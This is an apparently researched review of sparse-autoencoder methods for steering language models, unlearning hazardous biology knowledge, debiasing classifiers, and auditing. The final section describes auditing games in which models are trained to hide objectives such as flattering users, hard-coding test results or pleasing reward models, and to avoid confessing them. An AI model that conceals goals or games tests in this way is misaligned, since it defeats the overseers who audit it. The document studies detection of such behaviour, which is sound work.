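In the two Gemma models, early layers contained mostly input features and late layers mostly output features, and few features had high scores of both kinds. This helps explain why interpretability scores predict steering so poorly, since labels usually describe what activates a feature. Depth isn't the whole explanation, because even among late layers, keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of promoted tokens in a steered text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random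 made no difference.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering benchmark on Gemma-2-9B. The last two rows are the original results for other methods.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
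| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain did not depend on filtering. At layer 31, the unfiltered features already accounted for three-quarters of the total gain over the original benchmark, so something else in the set-up must have helped. One difference is the edit, which Arad and colleagues scale to the most active feature in the prompt and calculate without the reconstruction error. Compared with their own unfiltered result, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

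Filtering also changes the task, because it removes concepts along with their features. In a separate sample, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts, including those that SAE features steer badly. The filter may also remove the only feature for a concept that someone needs. Because the filtering score depends on a short list of tokens, it probably works better for a concept like hair than for politeness, which a writer can express without any characteristic word.

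### What labelled data and tuning add

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a paper that partly rebutted the benchmark's conclusion. They relabeled SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and the topic tags users had given those posts. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, then looked for features whose share was high when a tag was present and low when it was absent. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

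They then tested each match at 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions and chose its best strength by cross-validation, so that no answer counted towards both the choice and the score. On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as the original LoRA reference, but less well than prompting.

Tuning the steering strength individually probably explains little of this. According to the original benchmark's description, its team chose the strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose the strength, but when they tested 100 random features with the published labels, the scores roughly matched the original ones.

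Labelled data can't be the whole explanation either, because the Stanford team also used it to choose SAE features and gained nothing. But that team fixed the concept and searched for a feature that detects it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched features and concepts together and kept only the best matches, which favours concepts that the SAE represents well.

Those concepts also seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. A tag like "baseball" may make a clearer prompt than a typical automatically generated label. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, which was tested only on the original concepts.

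Easier concepts don't explain all of the improvement. On the concept rating alone, the new features scored nearly as well as prompting, while random features with published labels scored far lower. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their published labels, even without the output-score filter. The filter brought only a modest improvement, and using sparser SAEs made little difference. I think selecting features with labelled data contributed most. Confirming this would require testing SAE features, ReFT-r1 and LoRA on the same selected concepts, with the same labels and tuning.

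The ratings are somewhat uncertain, because Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that scored 0 for the concept even though they expressed it or something close to it. In one, steering with a "cavalry" feature had added a horse to a sentence about a chicken. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with publicly available SAEs, so the result may not extend beyond Gemma.

They don't recommend feature steering for most products. They call it "*controlled* damage" and expect prompting to remain hard to match, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. They see more use for steering in research, as a way to check feature labels. If strengthening a supposed "China" feature makes a model write about Beijing, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset that suggested it.

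### Changing the language of an answer

In one test, steering beat prompting, though not with SAE features. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well a method makes a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages and pairs every question with every target language. A classifier checks the language of each answer, and a language model rates the answer's relevance from 0 to 2. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the average relevance.

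| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Prompt with an instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Difference-in-means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Editing language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE features | 42.3 | – |

The prompts were simple instructions, such as "Respond in German", added after the question. Llama often did not follow them. When the target was English, it usually kept answering in the language of the question, and prompting scored only 7.1. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, followed the same instructions well, and prompting came out ahead. Even on Llama, the English instruction beat difference-in-means for six languages, including Swahili (83.8 against 49.8) and Maltese (68.7 against 15.6). These languages have relatively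 little training text, so their average activations may be a poor guide.

A weak prompt can make steering look better than it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which strengthening a group of SAE features helped Gemma-2-2B classify the sentiment of film reviews. Steering raised F1 from 45.3 to 82.5 with the worst of four prompts, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with the best. Switching from the worst prompt to the best, without steering, therefore improved F1 more than steering with the worst prompt did.

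The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 looks like a direct measurement of what an SAE costs, since both methods subtract averages. Plain difference-in-means subtracts the average activation in the source language from that in the target language. The SAE version subtracts average feature strengths and decodes the result. Because the decoder is linear, the decoded direction is

v_SAE = (difference in average activations) − (difference in average reconstruction errors)

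If the SAE reconstructed both languages equally well, the last term would be zero and the two methods would push in the same direction. The SAE method adds each token's reconstruction error back after the edit, so the gap can't come from information lost in the edited activation. But its steering direction can still miss any part of the language difference that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Such a failure is plausible for an SAE that was trained on little text in some of the 32 languages.

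Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the SAE's effect. Public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, and the selected settings used layer 25 for the SAE version but layer 20 for the plain one. The steering strength is also unclear, because the list of settings gives 5 for both methods while the text reports that SAE steering worked best at 15. Even using the same number for both wouldn't guarantee equally strong steering, because the benchmark rescales the SAE vector to length 1 before decoding it.

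The separate scores are at least partly consistent with the SAE version steering too weakly. Only 29.5% of its answers were in the target language, compared with 83.5% for plain difference-in-means. But its answers also scored lower on relevance, at 74.3% against 85.5%, so stronger steering might have damaged them further. The result is a good reason to try difference-in-means before training an SAE, but the size of the gap may be specific to these settings.

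### Steering only when a detector fires

The methods so far steer the model on every input, including those where it would have behaved well anyway. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that first predicts whether steering is necessary. It addresses two mistakes that AI agents make with tools such as search engines: calling a tool when none is suitable, and failing to call one that the task requires.

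The system uses neurons from each feed-forward layer instead of SAE features. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. Ke and colleagues select the neurons that contribute most when the model makes a mistake or avoids one. For each mistake, they train a detector on a small number of these neurons. To get the steering direction at each layer, they subtract the selected neurons' average contribution in failed cases from their average contribution in correct cases.

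Just before the model answers, the detectors estimate the probability of each mistake. If an unnecessary call is likely, the system steers the model away from calling a tool. If a missing call is likely, it steers the model towards calling one, and otherwise it does nothing.

Steering on every input reduced unnecessary calls but also suppressed useful ones. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, calls when no tool was available fell from 42.0% to 2.3% of cases, but correct calls also fell, from 76.7% to 58.1%. With the detectors, unnecessary calls across six models from three families fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%.

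To find out what mattered, the researchers replaced one part at a time in a smaller Qwen3 model:

| System | Unnecessary calls | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Detectors and steering directions | 3.4% | 91.1% |
| Detector decisions shuffled between inputs | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Random steering directions | 5.6% | 80.0% |

In this model, steering in random directions still removed most of the unnecessary calls when the detectors chose when to steer. Good timing therefore explains much of that improvement. The correct directions mattered more for recovering calls the model should have made. Neither substitute matched the full system in the Llama and Gemma models.

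Here too, detection did not carry over to steering, as steering through the neurons that the detector weighted most heavily worked no better than the controls. Random sets of neurons detected the mistakes almost as well as the selected ones, with AUCs at most 0.011 lower. The detection scores may also be too high, because Ke and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model made the mistake in all eight attempts or in none.

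Lamsiyah and colleagues report that constantly strengthening refusal features can impair unrelated abilities, and that newer SAE systems decide for each input whether to intervene. When such a system does better than constant steering, the improvement may come from that decision rather than from the sparse features. A developer could use the same kind of detector with any steering direction, whether or not it comes from an SAE.

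### A successful edit may use an unused route

Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can mislead. Their argument concerns activation patching, a more controlled kind of edit. A researcher runs a model on inputs A and B and, during the run on B, replaces the amount of some direction v in the activation with the amount from A. If v has length 1, the edit is

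h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

If the model then answers B as it would have answered A, v seems to carry the information that distinguishes them. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example of how this can mislead. Let h_A = (2, 0, 1) and h_B = (0, 0, 0), and let the model's output be the sum of the second and third entries, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first entry differs between the inputs, but the model ignores it. The second can affect the output but is 0 for both inputs, so only the third explains why the outputs differ.

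| Direction patched from A into B | B's activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First entry, (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry, (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mixture of the two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Third entry, (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the mixture changes the output, although patching along either of its parts alone does not. The mixture takes the difference between A and B from the first entry, which doesn't affect the output, and adds some of it to the second, which is normally inactive. Patching from B into A also works, changing A to (1, −1, 1) and its output from 1 to 0. Both tests give the same results for the mixture as for the direction the model actually uses.

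Steering can mislead even more easily, because the researcher chooses the size of the change. Adding 1 to the second entry of B raises the output to 1, even though that entry is the same for both inputs. An auditor who steers a model to learn what it represents could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. They studied a task where a model completes a sentence with the right name, and used an optimiser to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, even though earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also connect the problem to methods that edit facts by changing a model's weights. Such edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact, perhaps because they activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

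Makelov and colleagues accept that both parts of the mixture could be in use and cancel each other out most of the time, but they find this implausible because the same would have to be true of many feed-forward layers. They don't reject patching in general. In the same task, they found a direction that further experiments confirmed, and they consider edits to the residual stream less prone to the problem. A practical check is to split a direction into the part that later layers can respond to and the part they ignore, and test each separately.

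The difference can matter even to a developer who only wants to control the output. In the example, steering through the second entry leaves the third untouched, so the model's own computation continues alongside the edit. If the third entry fell to −1 on some input, it would cancel a push of 1 through the second.

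## Can sparse features remove a concept or a skill from a model?

Removing a concept or skill succeeds only if the model loses it and keeps the rest, whereas steering succeeds when a concept appears in the output. A forgetting score therefore means little without a retention score. Gradient ascent, for example, makes a model forget a text by training it to predict that text badly. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reports using it on a set of news articles. The model's score on questions about those articles fell from 29.5 to 0, but its score on questions about other news articles also fell, from 26.8 to 0.09.

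### Deleting a misleading cue by hand

If every professor in a training set is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier trained on their biographies can learn to recognise profession, gender or both, because the labels fit either equally well. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations for biographies of male professors and female nurses only, then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

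Their remedy, SHIFT, starts by finding the SAE features that most affect the classifier's accuracy, using gradients to estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero. A person then looks at texts that activate each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, retrains the classifier on the same one-sided data. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote feminine words in women's biographies. They made these judgments without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

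The table gives accuracy in percent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 means gender no longer affects the answer.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
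| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT beat the concept bottleneck, a classifier that uses only a text's similarity to each concept on a list. With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The person's choice of features worked at least as well as a choice based on gender labels. The researchers abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

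Marks thinks interpretability has an advantage in tasks like this, where no available data separates the wanted concept from the unwanted one. He isn't sure that SAEs help people notice a misleading cue, but he is impressed that people who know about the cue can remove it without labelled examples of it. His more serious example is a model that might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a human believes. It could be very hard to collect data that tells these apart. A commenter doubts that the problem will arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as they would into interpretability.

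Bias in Bios turned out to be a poor test of this argument. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a probe on the same one-sided data. The probe reached an accuracy of 93.7%, with 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. (That probe used layer 1. At layer 4, which the original classifier used, accuracy was 86.5%.)

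SHIFT seems to work partly by deleting words. Ten of its 55 features come from the embedding, the first step of the model, where an activation represents little more than the current token. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group.

Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He maintains that the conceptual argument holds. Deleting words works for gender because a few words reveal it, but there is no short list of words that reveals "what the human believes". However, the post's author knew of no research that had tried to separate concepts of that kind.

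### Removing directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, removes unwanted directions while a language model is training. If v is such a direction, with length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Later layers then receive nothing along the direction v, so training can't reduce the model's error by relying on it and has to find another solution. Preventative steering with persona vectors instead adds the unwanted direction during training. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) notes that concept ablation fine-tuning uses SAE concepts to change how a model generalises rather than to remove knowledge. The post about SHIFT lists concept ablation fine-tuning among follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, though in fairly artificial settings.

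Training a model on risky financial advice can generalise into broad bad behaviour, a problem called emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a milder intervention than removing a direction. It identifies features linked to misalignment and penalises them only when fine-tuning makes them stronger than in the original model. However, according to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), no method has yet prevented the problem robustly without considerable downsides.

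### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used its biology questions on two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The original model therefore scores 100%, and a model that guesses scores about 25%.

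Researchers chose features by comparing bioweapons-related papers with Wikipedia text. They dropped features that were active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens and, of the rest, kept those most often active on the papers. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they set its strength to a fixed value.

Setting a feature to zero didn't remove the knowledge. One feature responded to text about natural selection, and the researchers tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. That probability began to fall when they set the feature's strength between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge would probably be uncertain. A strength of −20 pushes the model strongly away from the concept,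 so this method is closer to steering than to deletion.

Farrell and colleagues compared their method with RMU, which fine-tunes a model until its activations on hazardous text point in a fixed random direction. Intervening on several SAE features at once could remove about as much knowledge as RMU, but it did more damage to answers about history, geography, computer science and ageing, and less to the prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that SAEs or the way of intervening would have to change a lot for the approach to be competitive. RMU also has side effects. After RMU, one model chose option A for 62% of the questions, so part of its low score may reflect a bias toward A rather than lost knowledge.

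### Intervening only when the topic comes up

Muhamed and colleagues kept the negative strengths but added a gate, in a method they call dynamic guardrails. For each input, they compute

ρ = (tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) / (all tokens)

If ρ is above a threshold, this method sets every chosen feature to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. The threshold is usually set so that about 5% of ordinary texts trigger the edit. A single biological term in a long history question will therefore rarely trigger it, whereas one active feature was enough in Farrell and colleagues' method.

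On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared the methods using only settings that kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on general questions. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' method, 50.0% with RMU and 29.6% with dynamic guardrails, which is close to guessing.

Muhamed and colleagues changed how they chose features as well as adding the gate, so they tested the two changes separately. At the same edit strength, the new choice of features lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by a further 8% on average without extra damage. Without the gate, strong edits still removed the hazardous knowledge but also hurt general knowledge. The gate therefore accounts for most of the improvement in retaining general knowledge.

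However, the general questions came from the same four subjects that Farrell and colleagues had used. None came from a biology course, although harmless biology is the knowledge most at risk. A test on news articles was stricter, because the articles to forget and those to keep came from the same source. The model's score on the first group fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the second fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. But its score for word-for-word recall of the articles it was supposed to forget fell by less than half, so it could still partly recite them.

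The guardrail leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off. It is better suited to a company that gives users access to a model only through its own servers. In that setting, it resisted relearning well, in which someone fine-tunes the model to recover what it lost. Without the guardrail, the RMU model scored higher than an ordinary model after both were trained on the hazardous questions themselves. With the guardrail running, the RMU model stayed near chance throughout, while the ordinary model slowly recovered.

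A company that controls the servers could also use a detector to block the request, as the misuse monitors do. The natural alternative to a gated edit is therefore a dense probe that triggers a refusal. Muhamed and colleagues compared guardrails with other unlearning methods, so their results don't show whether guardrails work better than this simpler setup.

### Making the change permanent

CRISP puts the suppression into the weights, so the finished model runs without an SAE. Ashuach and colleagues first choose features that are active more often, and more strongly, on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. They then fine-tune a small set of extra weights to minimise, in simplified form,

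α · (strength of the chosen features on hazardous text) + β · (change in activations on harmless text) + γ · (change in activations on sample sentences about the field)

The last term is meant to keep the model's writing fluent. After unlearning, many models can no longer write normally about the field. Given the harmless opening "Viral replication requires host cells", a model treated with an older method, ELM, continued with "blah blah blah" and changed the subject.

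The table shows the results for biology, where the questions to forget include those the original model got wrong. As before, guessing gives about 25%.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | General knowledge | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
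| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP's main advantage is that it preserves more of the knowledge a model should keep. On Gemma, the older methods removed slightly more of the target knowledge but also much more ordinary biology knowledge. On Llama, CRISP scored best on every measure, although fluency still fell by more than a third.

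Ashuach and colleagues also combine forgetting, retention and writing quality into one overall score, which is much less informative because it gives too little weight to forgetting. The original Llama model scores 56.6 on biology, ahead of RMU at 52.5 and not far behind CRISP at 60.1. The original models beat both older methods in all four tests, two on biology and two on cybersecurity. On cybersecurity with Gemma, the original also beat CRISP, by 52.6 to 49.0. In total, the original models, which still have all their hazardous knowledge, outscored nine of the twelve unlearned ones.

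Choosing features by their labels can miss relevant ones. CRISP selected one feature labelled as being about flowers and another labelled as being about financial crises. Closer inspection showed that the first also responded to viral replication and the second to poisoning and terrorism. Someone choosing by label would have left out both. CRISP found them by comparing feature activity on two collections of text, which someone has to supply.

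The researchers don't claim that the knowledge is gone. Some of it may remain spread across the model's activations, and they leave open whether someone could deliberately extract it.

### Removing language from search results

Removing a concept can also make a system more useful. Many search engines store each document as an embedding and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. These embeddings represent a text's language as well as its meaning, so in a multilingual collection, documents in the query's language look more relevant than they are. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with Chinese queries on a collection divided equally among ten languages. On average, 17.4 of the top 20 results were irrelevant, and 17.0 of those were in Chinese.

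LangSAE trains an SAE on the embeddings and records how often each feature is active in each language. It then deletes features that are active in at least 99.9% of the texts in the query's or document's language, along with features that reach this level in several languages. The decoder turns the remaining features back into an embedding of the original size, so the search engine needs no other change. The edit takes about 0.04 milliseconds, roughly 18 times faster than computing a new embedding, and doesn't require the original text.

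A single score can measure both forgetting and retention here, because losing meaning would make the search results worse. The researchers used nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list.

| Embeddings | Belebele (10 languages) | XQuAD (6 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Dominant directions removed | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Passed through the SAE, nothing deleted | 0.541 | 0.720 |
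| LangSAE | 0.653 | 0.861 |

LangSAE improved the original scores by 21.9% and 20.6%. The third row shows that the gain comes from deleting features rather than from the SAE's reconstruction. On Belebele, the score for Chinese queries rose from 0.340 to 0.695, but for Russian queries it stayed at about 0.27.

Whether this needs an SAE is less clear. LangSAE requires a language label for every text, and neither alternative in the table uses one. A feature that is active in nearly every Chinese text may also have nearly the same strength in all of them, in which case deleting it is roughly the same as subtracting a fixed vector from every Chinese embedding. Subtracting the average Chinese embedding might have much the same effect, without a dictionary of 262,144 features. The dictionary is also not very sparse, since a typical embedding has 1,024 entries but about 3,457 active features.

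### The dictionary or the machinery around it

An unlearning method needs a dictionary of features, a rule for choosing among them, and often a gate or a retention loss. Farrell and colleagues tested how much the features themselves matter by using the chosen features to determine when to intervene, but suppressing a random feature in their place. On Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. On the older Gemma 2B, random features worked just as well. In that model, the SAE seems to have served mainly as a detector, with any large disturbance being enough to cause the forgetting.

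Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, kept the method fixed and varied the dictionary. They taught four models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author at a time. Their measure, selectivity, is

(increase in error on the author to forget) / (increase in error on the other authors)

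| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries greatly helped the two larger models but did not help the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary gives separate features to authors who would otherwise share them. In Llama, the overlap between the features active for the author to forget and those active for the other authors fell from 0.94 to 0.33. But nearly all of that fall came before the dictionary reached 16,000 features, and selectivity kept rising after that.

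Better reconstruction could explain part of the result. The edited model runs on the SAE's output without the reconstruction error added back, and the researchers compare it with the original model, which has no SAE. Suppose suppressing the features adds 1 to the error on the author to forget and nothing to the error on the others. If poor reconstruction adds 1 to both, selectivity is 2/1, or 2. If a larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction damage to 0.2, selectivity rises to 1.2/0.2, or 6, although the features are no more specific than before.

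Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment to separate these influences. It would test each dictionary with the same selection rules, with and without a gate. It would also test directions computed from raw activations, and would use the same labels and tuning throughout. Until someone runs this experiment, they consider it a hypothesis that gating or selection produces the gains.

The results suggest why some methods cause less collateral damage than others. Farrell and colleagues' edit took effect wherever a chosen feature was active and caused the most damage. Dynamic guardrails limit the edit with a gate, CRISP with a retention loss, and LangSAE with a language label that determines which features to delete. SHIFT deletes its features on every input, but its classifier has only one task, so there is little else to damage.

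Marks's condition, that no labelled data isolates the concept, doesn't explain most of these successes. LangSAE uses language labels, and CRISP and the standard guardrails start from collections of hazardous text. Apart from SHIFT, the best evidence for his condition is a version of the guardrails that uses no such collection. Muhamed and colleagues searched published feature labels for "Biology" and took the 20 most relevant features, whereas a dense probe would have needed examples. With the best of several thresholds, this version still outperformed RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method. But features chosen for "Biology" probably respond to harmless biology as well, so the guardrails would impair that too, and the retention questions would hardly have detected it.

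## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Unlike someone removing hazardous biology from a model, an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. Researchers use auditing games to measure whether a tool helps. They train a model to have an unusual behaviour and give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is. The tool's score is how much more often the investigator finds the behaviour with the tool than without it.

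Much of the optimism about SAEs as auditing tools comes from a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, pleasing the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting active SAE features. But the game involved a single model, and the teams combined several techniques, so it couldn't show how much the SAEs added. The same people also can't repeat the game, because they already know the answer.

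### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start over as often as needed. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, making 56 models in total.

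The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it. To plant a behaviour, the researchers used either 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrate it, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model showed it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers collected confessions with hostile prompts and had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the rewritten answers and on chats that demonstrate the behaviour. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalises the original confessions, and it made confessions rarer.

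The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most runs it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool, so a success rate over all 56 models is based on 896 runs.

Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator gets text from the target. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns the results at once. Another tool, Petri, supplies summaries of automated conversations that test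 the target for misconduct.

The researchers also tested five white-box tools:

- SAE features active on 50 general prompts, with their labels
- the logit lens, which applies the model's output map to an intermediate activation to see which words it favours
- steering towards honesty
- steering with a direction based on prefilled confessions
- activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it must hint at a secret word such as "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the aim of the game and the word. However, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle may answer well by reconstructing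 the surrounding text from an activation and using that text alone, in which case an investigator could have learned as much by reading the transcript.

### What raised the success rate

| Tool added to chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
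| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools give the investigator the same kind of access to the target as their unscaffolded versions, which didn't help at all, so the gain comes from the second model's prompts. The gain is also concentrated in the models that learned their behaviour from documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Those models had trained on plain text, so asking them to continue plain text can bring out what they learned. Much of the best tool's lead may therefore come from how the researchers made the targets.

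White-box tools depended even more on the type of target. The table compares their average success with that of chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Chats | SFT | Almost none (both about 34%) |
| Chats | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

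The rise to 46.9% is an average across tools with very different results. Honesty steering lowered success on those models by 11 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from SAEs or the logit lens on any type of model, so most of the gain came from activation oracles and confession-based steering. On the hardest targets, which were trained on chats and with KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

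SAEs did help in one case. A model trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it used SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions. Activation oracles did better, succeeding in 14 runs, as did two of the scaffolded tools, with 15. This was one of 12 models the researchers had used to develop and tune their tools, which makes it a favourable example.

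The weak result for SAEs applies to one dictionary from Goodfire. This dictionary appears to be the one that Jiang and colleagues suspected of missing many features related to harmful content. Using general prompts may also have hidden some behaviours, since a feature tied to a narrow situation is unlikely to be active outside it.

### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. While building their tools, they checked whether the outputs contained information about the hidden behaviour, but tools that did well on this check often made no difference in the full auditing game.

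One reason is that the investigator underuses its tools or uses them badly. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words the target would probably have used anyway.

Misleading output can also leave the investigator less time for ordinary questions. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not learned, and the investigator followed these false leads. In runs with Petri's summaries, the investigator asked the target about a third as many questions as in runs with chat alone. With the summaries, it found excessive deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37, compared with 60).

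Correct evidence helps only if it leads the investigator to the right hypothesis. For a model that hard-codes test results, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Likewise, when black-box evidence from Petri's summaries described a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the investigator mistook this for flattery.

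Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest investigator available, and a person or a more capable agent might have done better with the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But better agents would also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so it is unclear whether results with white-box tools would improve more than the chat baseline.

### The test model's training changes the result

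Given the differences between the four types of target, a benchmark may mostly measure how its models were trained. AuditBench can't settle this, because its models also differ in how strongly they show their behaviour, and a stronger behaviour is easier to find.
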